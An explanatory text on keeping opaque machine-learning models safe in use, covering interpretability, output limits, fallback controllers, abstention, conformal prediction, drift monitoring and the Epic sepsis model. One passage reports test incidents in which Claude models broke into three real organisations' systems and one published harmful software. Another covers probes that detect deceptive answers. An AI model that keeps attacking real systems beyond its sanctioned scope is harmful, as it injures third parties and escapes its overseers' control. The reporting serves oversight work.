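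They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and removed parts until they had the smallest circuit that could still do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, and the circuit for it has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

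Another circuit detects whether a list contains other lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Very long lists did cause this mistake in the circuit, the full model and ordinary networks of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a clear diagram because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure that nobody had programmed.

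A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in most cases, but showed that the removal step can produce misleading ones. One circuit of about 30 parts performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after men's names and "when" after women's, with over 95% accuracy. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun for 81% of sentences whose two names had the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits nearly always chose the wrong one. The post attributes these failures to the method of removing parts and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids part of the problem by studying weights one at a time, and reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights.

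Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it was still difficult in November 2026 to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A bank can't buy a sparse language model good enough to read its loan files. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing networks instead.

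### Readability or tested reliability

Rudin proposes a rule for certain high-stakes decisions: nobody may use an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. Sellers would then have to look for a readable model before offering an opaque one. She has worked on many high-stakes problems in health care, criminal justice and finance, and writes that she has never found one that needed a fully opaque model. She argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. A readable model also helps people account for relevant information missing from the data. If a loan officer learns that an applicant has just inherited money, the officer can see how many points the applicant lost because of her debts and adjust the score.

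*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning don't try to build a readable model. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, reports the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's view that lawmakers could require readable models wherever they perform as well as opaque ones.

The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both, because patients got better. A plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than patients' improvement, since medicine has often had a good theory for a treatment that turned out not to work. If an opaque model finds 95 of 100 cancers and a readable one finds 90, a hospital that chooses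 the readable one will miss five more cancers.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related argument in 2021 that people may believe an algorithm's results if it yields "most of the time, trustworthy results", whether or not they can see inside it. Doboszewski and Elder adopt this argument for astronomy. Evidence of an algorithm's reliability can come from checks against known answers, a record of successful use, and agreement with other methods. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability alone doesn't justify acting on a result, because a doctor also has to consider what the patient wants.

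The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, which accuracy on old records doesn't meet. Regulators want to know what happens to patients who take a drug, and the equivalent for a model is a trial in which it influences decisions. The pneumonia networks predicted well on old records, but a trial might have revealed the asthma pattern only after patients had died at home. Someone reading a model can catch such a fault before the trial, provided they recognise it as a fault. A hospital should do both if it can, because a trial can also catch faults that seem reasonable to someone reading the model.

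Rudin and London disagree in practice only when the readable model is less accurate. Rudin's rule allows the opaque model then, but she doubts that this happens often. She is usually right about tables of data. London's argument applies more often to X-rays and text, but it requires good evidence that the opaque model is reliable. Rudin cites a network that relied partly on the word "portable" on the X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine. Such a network can do well in one hospital's tests and fail at another hospital with different equipment.

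### Are human decision-makers any more transparent?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. People accept a judge's stated reasons without examining her brain, although psychologists have shown that such reasons can be wrong. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as the reason. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should only have to give the kind of reasons people give each other.

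Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do justify stricter standards for algorithms. One reason is scale. A loan officer with an odd prejudice affects the few hundred people she sees, and an applicant she refuses may do better with a colleague, whereas the lender's network applies the same mistake to all 10,000 applicants a month. People can also predict each other's mistakes fairly well from experience, but have much less basis for predicting a network's. Finally, an officer can answer follow-up questions and take responsibility, even if her answers are imperfect.

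The objection is a good reason not to reject a tested network in favour of an untested loan officer, but it is no reason to choose the network over a points score, which is more transparent than either the network or the officer.

### Build, measure, price

The lender should build the readable model first. It can train an additive model and a points score on its past loans, show the curves to experienced loan officers, and correct whatever they find wrong in the data. This work is useful even if the lender later chooses a network, which it should train on the corrected data.

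Next, the lender should measure the gap on new applications. Suppose the points score gets 5.2% of decisions wrong and the network 5%, as before, and they disagree about 3% of applicants. A gap that small could easily be chance, and the lender would need about 30,000 applications, or three months' worth, to be reasonably sure it isn't. Reviewers only need to check the 900 applications on which the models disagree, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. If the points score is wrong in 480 of the 900 and the network in 420, the network is probably better. At 10 euros a file, the review costs 9,000 euros. The lender should also compare the models separately for groups such as weekly earners.

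Finally, the lender should calculate what the difference in accuracy is worth. The network makes 20 fewer mistakes a month, which saves 72,000 euros a year at 300 euros per mistake. The earlier fault with weekly pay cost an extra 355,000 euros because nobody knew its cause. If the lender expects a failure like that more than once every five years, the points score is cheaper. If regular checks would cut the extra cost to a tenth, the network is still the better choice unless such failures happen more than about twice a year. A hospital choosing a model for X-rays can do the same calculation, but the difference in accuracy may be much larger and each mistake may be fatal.

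## Limiting what an opaque model may decide or do

A lender that chooses the network over the points score still can't say why a particular applicant will get a loan, but it can limit the losses from the network's decisions. Suppose ordinary software blocks any automatic loan above 5,000 euros and caps each day's automatic lending at a million euros. Even if every borrower defaults, the lender can't lose more than a million euros on one day's automatic loans. As long as the software works, the lender can be sure of this without understanding any of the network's 15,100 weights.

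Such a limit protects only against the harm it was designed for. A cap on lending, for example, does not protect people the network wrongly refuses. To protect them, the lender could let the network approve loans but not refuse them. If the network would refuse 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants, loan officers would have to decide those cases, at a cost of 40,000 euros a month.

### Inputs, outputs and permissions

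Makers of automated vehicles specify an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds and weather in which the vehicle may drive itself. A lender can similarly limit its model, for example to applicants aged 18 to 75 who have monthly incomes of 900 to 10,000 euros and left no fields blank. Software then sends all other applications to a loan officer.

This would have caught some of the errors caused by the earlier fault with weekly pay. If the software misread 600 euros a week as 600 a month, instead of about 2,600, the application would have fallen outside the domain. An income of 1,000 euros a week would still have been missed, because 1,000 a month is within the domain. Simple ranges also miss odd combinations, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 15 years in her job.

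Other rules apply to the network's outputs. The lender's software might block any loan whose repayments exceed a third of the applicant's income. It should calculate that ratio from the application, because a rule that relies on the model's figures can repeat the model's mistake. The lender also needs a limit on the total amount lent, since a cap of 5,000 euros per loan doesn't stop 200 fraudulent loans of 4,900 euros each.

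Permissions determine what a model can access. The lender's network takes in 50 numbers and returns one, so it doesn't need to connect to the payment system. A language model that reads applicants' documents has to open files, but only those of the current applicant, and it doesn't need an email account. Telling it not to send emails is a weaker protection than giving it no account, because it may not follow the instruction.

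The lender can also make decisions easier to undo, for example by waiting a day before paying out a loan. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and the fault with weekly pay went on for three months.

### A simple fallback that can take over

Engineers use the *Simplex* pattern to run a controller they don't trust alongside a simpler one they do. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied it to a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. A neural network with 769 weights and constants controlled the motor, but ran in an isolated part of the computer with no direct access to it. The system works as follows:

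1. The protected part of the computer measures the angles of the pendulum and its supporting arm, and how fast they are changing. It sends these figures to the network.
2. The network returns a command for the motor.
3. Every two milliseconds, a monitor calculates how close the pendulum is to becoming unrecoverable and checks that the network is replying on time.
4. If both checks pass, the protected part sends the network's command to the motor. Otherwise it uses a command from the simple controller.
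5. The simple controller stays in charge until the pendulum is close to balance, and then the network takes over again.

The monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where x contains the four measurements and P is a table of numbers calculated in advance. If the index is below 1, the simple controller should be able to rebalance the pendulum. The network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents constant switching between the two controllers. In the traditional version of Simplex, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*).

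With this pattern, engineers have to prove the safety of the monitor and the simple fallback controller instead of the network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the fallback's safety with checks while the system runs. The method uses no information about the inside of either controller. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

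A monitor's most dangerous mistake is to classify an unsafe state as safe. Nesti and colleagues found no such mistakes in simulations that varied the pendulum's properties by 5%, but they note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. One bad command could also push the pendulum past recovery before the monitor's next check. A full guarantee therefore requires predicting the next state before sending the command, a step they left out because time and computing resources were limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

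*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to perform as well as the network. The lender could use its points score. Switching to it for a month would cause about 6,000 euros of extra harm, far less than deciding every case by hand would cost. But the points score would not have helped with the weekly-pay fault, because it would have received the same wrong incomes.

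Lending also lacks a state that is clearly safe for everyone. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in Simplex, because designers must separate safe states from unsafe ones. They can do this for a car by calculating whether it might reach an obstacle. But a lender that responds to a fault by refusing everyone protects its own money and harms the applicants.

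### Passing on the least confident cases

A model *abstains* when it passes a case on instead of deciding it. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, give the usual form. The model decides a case x only if its confidence v(x) is at least some threshold τ. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases the model decides ÷ all cases

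selective error = wrong decisions the model makes ÷ cases the model decides

For the lender, a simple measure of confidence is how far the predicted risk lies from the cut-off for a loan. The bank in the first example could use this measure when it sends applicants with a p close to 0.20 to a loan officer. Suppose the lender refers the 20% of applications about which its network is least confident:

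| | Applications | Network's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network decides | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| Referred to a loan officer | 2,000 | 340 | 17% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

Coverage is 80% and selective error is 2%. If the lender had chosen the 2,000 cases at random, they would have contained about 100 of the errors, and the network would still have got 5% of the rest wrong. The improvement therefore depends on the network tending to be less confident when it is wrong. The network would have got 340 of the 2,000 cases wrong, and the lender avoids those errors only if its loan officers do better.

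At 10 euros a case, referring the 2,000 cases to loan officers costs 20,000 euros a month. Each mistake costs an applicant 300 euros, so the referrals are worth the money if the officers make at least 67 fewer mistakes on those cases than the network would have.

One way for the lender to choose the threshold is Chow's 1970 rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) summarises as abstaining when a decision's expected cost is too high. If loan officers were always right, the lender should refer any case with more than a 3.3% chance of error (10 ÷ 300). The rule requires accurate estimates of that chance. Alternatively, the lender can choose the coverage it wants and find the threshold from past cases. To refer 20%, it would take 1,000 applications that the network didn't train on, rank them by confidence, and set the threshold just above the 200th lowest score.

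Another option is to set a maximum acceptable error rate and automate as many cases as possible within that limit. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for neural networks in 2017. They used the network's highest output probability as its confidence and chose a threshold that kept the error below a set level with high probability.

Abstention can make a model fairer or less fair. In an earlier example, 5% of applicants were paid weekly, and the network got 24% of their applications wrong, compared with 4% for people paid monthly. Suppose the network is usually confident when it is wrong about weekly earners, so that the lender refers only 100 of the 500, with 20 of the 120 errors:

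| Applicants | Error rate before abstention | Automatic decisions | Errors | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid monthly | 4% | 7,600 | 60 | 0.8% |
| Paid weekly | 24% | 400 | 100 | 25% |

The average still falls from 5% to 2%, but all the improvement goes to people paid monthly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an "insidious failure mode", because abstention seems to work well until someone checks each group. It also found that abstention can work well if the model is already equally accurate for every group.

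Lenders and colleagues propose a model that also abstains when a decision looks unfair. It first checks whether the applicant belongs to a group it tends to treat worse, then compares her with similar people inside and outside a favoured group. Because the checks use readable rules, a loan officer can see why the model referred the case.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model, however opaque. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a version called split conformal prediction, which the lender could use to predict who will repay:

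1. Train the network on some past loans and set aside 999 others whose outcomes are known.
2. For each of the 999, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. A high score means that the outcome was a surprise.
3. Sort the scores. For a 90% guarantee, take the 900th lowest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new applicant, list every outcome whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 30%.

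If the network estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10%, the set contains only "repay". At 55%, it contains both "repay" and "default", and the lender can refer the case.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new applicant resembles the 999 earlier borrowers, her score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This is true however the network works and even if it predicts poorly, although a poor network produces more sets that contain both outcomes.

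Statisticians call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", but in work on abstention the word means the share of cases that a model decides. Confusing the two can easily mislead a lender that automates every case whose set contains a single answer. Suppose 10% of all sets miss the right answer and 30% contain both outcomes. The sets with both outcomes are always right, so all the misses fall among the other 70%, and about 14% of the single answers are wrong.

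The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration loans. With 999 loans, the true coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%, but with 99 it could easily be as low as 84%.

Coverage can be high on average but low for some groups. If 95% of borrowers are paid monthly and 5% weekly, coverage of 92% for the first group and 52% for the second averages 90%. The lender can correct this by calibrating separately for each group, if it has enough past loans from both. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, offer a method that guarantees coverage for each group in a chosen collection. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when the facts about a person vary continuously, a method that guaranteed coverage for every individual without further assumptions would have to give answers too broad to be informative.

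Equalising coverage means raising it for weekly earners, so the method has to give them more sets that contain both "repay" and "default". A loan officer learns nothing from such a set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) proposes that equalising coverage can therefore make human decisions less fair.

The guarantee can also fail under *drift*, a change in the incoming cases or in what they mean. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, tested it on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. With a target of 90%, coverage was 85.2%, compared with 89.9% when they shuffled the same data to remove any change over time. In another test, they used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the 2020 presidential vote would change in the rest of the country, and coverage fell to 74.3%. Giving more weight to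 recent or similar cases raised coverage to about 89% for electricity and 82–84% for the election.

A lender has a version of this problem from the start, because it calibrates only on people it approved, while new applicants include people it would have refused. The guarantee may not hold for those people, and the lender can't check without lending to some of them.

### How limits fail

A model can be very confident about a case unlike any it has seen. If someone enters the refused applicant's six years in her job as 72, the number of months, the four-weight loan formula lowers her p from 0.55 to 0.002. That is far from the cut-off, which is all that confidence measures here, so the bank wouldn't refer her case, although no one has held a job for 72 years. A range check would catch this mistake. For cases that are strange in less obvious ways, some researchers combine abstention with a separate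 test for unfamiliar inputs, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes. Attackers can also make a network confidently wrong by altering an input too slightly for people to notice.

A general-purpose language model has no natural operating domain. The lender can list sensible ranges for 50 numbers, but it can't list every kind of letter that an applicant might upload. It can limit the task instead, for example by using the model only to sort documents into payslips, bank statements and "other", and rejecting any other output. The worst the model can then do is misfile a document, though a misfiled payslip could still lead to a wrong refusal. If the model can also answer applicants and change their records, it can do harm in many more ways, and the lender will have trouble listing them all.

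Exceptions can gradually undermine a limit. A manager might exempt returning customers from the 5,000-euro cap, then people with guarantors, then applicants from a trusted broker. Five such exceptions, each independently covering 5% of applications, would together exempt about 23% of applications. The lender can slow this by giving every exception an end date and counting how many loans use it.

A limit can also be missing without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models tried to break into simulated computer systems. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. Neither company knew. The models gained access to the real systems of three organisations, mostly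 while treating them as part of the exercise. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but another carried on.

To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had left out the safeguards it uses in its public products, so the safety of the tests depended heavily on their isolation. In one case, a model published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site automatically removed it after about an hour. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until July, when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

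The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. It is much easier to test the limit directly, by trying to reach an outside website from each test machine before the models start. Anthropic's list of measures that could have helped includes checking all routes to the internet and watching the logs as the tests ran.

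The lender can test its own limits the same way. If someone enters a 5,000-euro cap as 500,000 because the payment software counts in cents, but the rule compares that figure with loan amounts in euros, the network can approve loans of up to 500,000 euros. Nobody will notice as long as it approves only small loans. A made-up application for 6,000 euros, from someone the network would certainly approve, would reveal the mistake. The lender should run this test before the network goes live and after every change to the software.

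## Monitoring an opaque model in use

A made-up application can show only that a limit works on the day of the test. The network may be unreliable six months later, after the lender's software, its applicants or the economy has changed. To catch faults that appear after launch, the lender has to keep recording the network's inputs and outputs and what happens afterwards, and compare these records with earlier ones. The lender can do this without knowing why the network gives any particular score.

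| What to watch | Fault it can reveal | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Misread or missing data, new kinds of applicant | Hours or days |
| Scores and refusal rates | A changed model, or an input fault that affects many people | Days |
| Confidence | Applicants the network finds hard to classify (but not confident mistakes) | Days |
| Results by group | A fault that affects only some applicants | Days, or longer for a small group |
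| Overrides by loan officers | Decisions that look wrong to an experienced person | Days or weeks |
| Complaints | Harm that people notice and know how to report | Weeks or months |
| Repayment | Loans the network should have refused | Months or years |

A daily check of refusals by pay period would have exposed the earlier fault with weekly pay after one day instead of three months. About 17 weekly earners apply each day, and the fault made the network refuse all of them. It normally refuses 60% of them, so the chance of it refusing all 17 without a fault is about one in 6,000 (0.6¹⁷).

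### Measuring drift

Lenders often measure drift with the *population stability index*. They sort applicants into bands, such as monthly incomes below and above 900 euros, and compare each band's share of applicants now (a) with its share in an earlier period (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little has changed. Suppose 1% of applicants used to fall in the lower band, and the fault moves 80% of weekly earners into it. Weekly earners are only 5% of applicants, so the lower band's overall share rises to about 5% and the index is 0.06, which is below the threshold. The index for weekly earners alone is 4.7. The lender should therefore calculate the index separately for each group it might treat differently.

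Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, sort the causes of drift in hospitals into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. A routine update to record-keeping software can unintentionally change the definition of an input, much as the lender's software did. Payment rules can also alter the data. Hospitals documented more sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after they began to be paid differently for it than for other causes of death. Finlayson and colleagues want IT departments to flag every change to systems that feed a model. This takes little effort and gives whoever investigates an alarm a list of possible causes.

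### Outcomes that never arrive

When a borrower defaults, the lender learns that the network was wrong to approve her, but it does not learn whether an applicant the network refused would have repaid. If the network became far too strict, the borrowers it approved would therefore have an excellent repayment record.

The lender can learn more by lending to a few people whom the network would refuse. Suppose it picks 40 of the 4,000 refused applicants at random each month and lends each of them 500 euros. If 30% repay nothing, this costs 6,000 euros a month. After a year the lender has made 480 of these loans and can estimate the default rate among refused applicants to within about four percentage points. People may find 500 euros easier to repay than 5,000, so the estimate could be too low for larger loans.

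Reviewers can also recheck the files. They would notice if the software had misread an applicant's pay, but they can't tell whether she would have repaid the loan.

In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists the lack of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works. Asking users is a poor substitute. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy.

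### How many decisions to recheck

The lender's network decides 8,000 cases a month automatically and gets 2% of them wrong. To notice if that rate rises, the lender can have reviewers recheck a random sample. The number they need is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the usual error rate and p₁ is the higher rate the lender wants to detect. The figure 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 2% to 3%, n is about 1,400. At the usual rate, 1,400 decisions contain 28 errors on average, and the lender should raise the alarm at 37 errors. If the rate has risen to 3%, the average is 42, and a sample will contain at least 37 about four times in five.

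A rise to 6% takes only about 120 rechecks, because the required number falls roughly with the square of the difference. (The formula is rough for samples this small, and an exact calculation gives about 130.)

At 10 euros a file, 1,400 rechecks cost 14,000 euros. A rise in the error rate to 3% means 80 more mistakes a month, which cost applicants 24,000 euros. The lender could save money by rechecking only 350 decisions a month, but it would need four months to collect its sample, and the extra mistakes would cost applicants 96,000 euros in that time. Even if the error rate stays the same, a monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

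Random rechecks are a poor way to find faults that are rare or affect only a small group. A fault that spoils one automatic decision in 1,000 raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.1%. Detecting that would take about 123,000 rechecks, more than the network decides automatically in 15 months. Weekly earners account for 400 of the automatic decisions each month, so a random sample of 1,400 decisions includes about 70 of theirs. If their error rate is normally 2%, the lender will probably notice a rise only if it reaches 8% or more. The lender can recheck more decisions about weekly earners, but even rechecking all of them would take three and a half months to detect a rise to 3%. Made-up test applications and daily checks of inputs are more useful for rare faults and small groups.

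### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers did not publish what they called the first independent validation until June 2021.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

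The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them (12%). Random alerts would have achieved 7%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the cases where a warning is most useful.

Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

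Epic and the researchers had measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. A later study of 77,000 patients supports this explanation. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, hardly better than chance, before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

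Complexity did not cause the problem, because the first version was a form of logistic regression. Epic also says that customers could see the full formula and the inputs. The inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who noticed them might have guessed that the model was following clinicians' suspicions, but she would still have needed timed records to find out how much this mattered.

### What later studies found

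Epic released a second version in 2022, with a new definition of sepsis. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company began work on it in February 2021, before the critical study appeared. The new version combines many decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the first. Epic lets each hospital adjust it to local data.

The second version is also more accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same health systems. The second version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test.

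Each hospital still has to check the model for itself. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. False alarms also remain common, since only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert at these thresholds had sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, and 95 were using the second.

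These results share a weakness with many studies of models in use. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can therefore be counted as correct because it prompted those orders, and an untreated patient is never counted as a missed case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version came in, which suggests that the alerts did not create many extra cases.

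Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether a model helps patients. In a trial that predates the second version, emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the model's warnings. A model that adds little on a ward may still help in a busy emergency department.

### An alarm with two explanations

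In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan complained that the sepsis model was raising too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled routine operations. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise came from about 410 additional alerts a day.

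Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, argue that the alerts were spurious because of drift, as COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that the remaining patients were also sicker on average, so the model may have been right to raise more alerts. They did not measure its accuracy, and the number of alerts doesn't show whether they were correct. The hospital still had good reason to pause the alerts, because even correct ones can overwhelm nurses in a crisis.

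Monitoring for change also misses a fault that has been there from the start. In the eight weeks before COVID-19 arrived, the daily share of patients with alerts stayed at 9% or 10%, so a drift monitor would have raised no alarm, even though the same model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan. Only a check against real outcomes could expose that fault, so a hospital should make one before relying on a model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a new model at first without showing its output to clinicians.

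### What to log

To find the cause of an alarm, someone has to reconstruct individual decisions. For each one, the lender should store:

- the version of the network and of the software that feeds it
- the application as the applicant filled it in, and the 50 inputs as the network received them
- the score
- the settings in force, such as the cut-off for a loan and the cap on its size
- what happened next, including any override and who made it

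With these records, an investigator could have compared "600 euros a week" on an application with the 600 euros a month that reached the network, and found the fault within minutes. Storing the inputs, at fifty numbers for each of 10,000 applications, takes only about four megabytes a month.

A language model needs fuller logs because it can give different answers to the same input. The lender should keep the instructions, every document the model read, the settings that control randomness, and any actions the model took through other software. Rao and colleagues note that such records are often scattered across many machines. An investigator can match them if every system records the same application number. The logs also contain personal data, so the lender must restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them. Staff repairing a fault should not be able to erase them, the way OpenAI's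 staff accidentally erased its agents' messages before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Updates that nobody announces

If the supplier changes the network without telling the lender, earlier records become a poor guide to how the network behaves. For example, the lender might be collecting its 1,400 rechecks over four months when the supplier installs a new version halfway through. If the old version gets 2% of decisions wrong and the new one 3%, the sample will contain about 35 errors. The chance of reaching the alarm level of 37 is then about 40%, compared with 80% if the new version had run for all four months. The lender would also still be using a cut-off and confidence threshold it chose for the old version.

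The contract should therefore require a version number with every score and notice before any change. To check on the supplier, the lender can run the same 200 stored applications through the network every night. Identical inputs should give identical scores, so any difference means that the network or the software around it has changed. This test requires no rechecks or outcomes. It is less decisive for a language model, whose answers can vary even for identical inputs, so the lender would have to compare how often each kind of answer appears.

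### Monitors that read internal activity

If the supplier provides neuron values, the lender can also monitor them with a probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues found that probes on a language model performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether probes could detect deceptive answers. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. In a service that gives a million honest answers a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 10,000 false alarms for someone to review each day. Reading a model's chain of thought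 is another way to monitor it, but this works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning.

The lender could use its probe for self-employment to detect drift that none of the 50 inputs records directly. If the probe's estimate of the share of self-employed applicants doubled in a month, the lender would know that its applicants, its data or the network had changed. The lender should check the version number first, because an unannounced update could cause the jump by changing the neurons' roles. If the version is the same, someone has to read a sample of the applications to find out who the applicants are and whether the network is treating them properly.

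## Human review of an opaque model's output

Each month the lender's network refers its 2,000 least confident cases to loan officers, who can uphold or overturn the decision it would have made. The number of mistakes this prevents depends on the officers' working conditions. Under bad conditions, review can cause more mistakes than it prevents.

A loan officer needs information that the network lacks, such as the payslip itself or a phone call to the employer. If she sees only the 50 inputs and the score, she is unlikely to notice that the software misread a weekly wage. She also needs enough time. At 15 minutes a case, the 2,000 referrals take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time staff. She needs the authority to overrule the network, too. If overturning a decision takes a written justification and a manager's signature, while agreeing takes one click, she will tend to agree.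 Finally, she needs to hear whether the people she approved repaid, and what later rechecks of her refusals found, or she can't learn which of her overrides were mistakes.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed similar conditions in 2024. They say an effective overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An officer whose bonus depends on clearing files quickly may not meet the last condition. Human review is impossible for some systems. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough to intervene.

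### When review makes things worse

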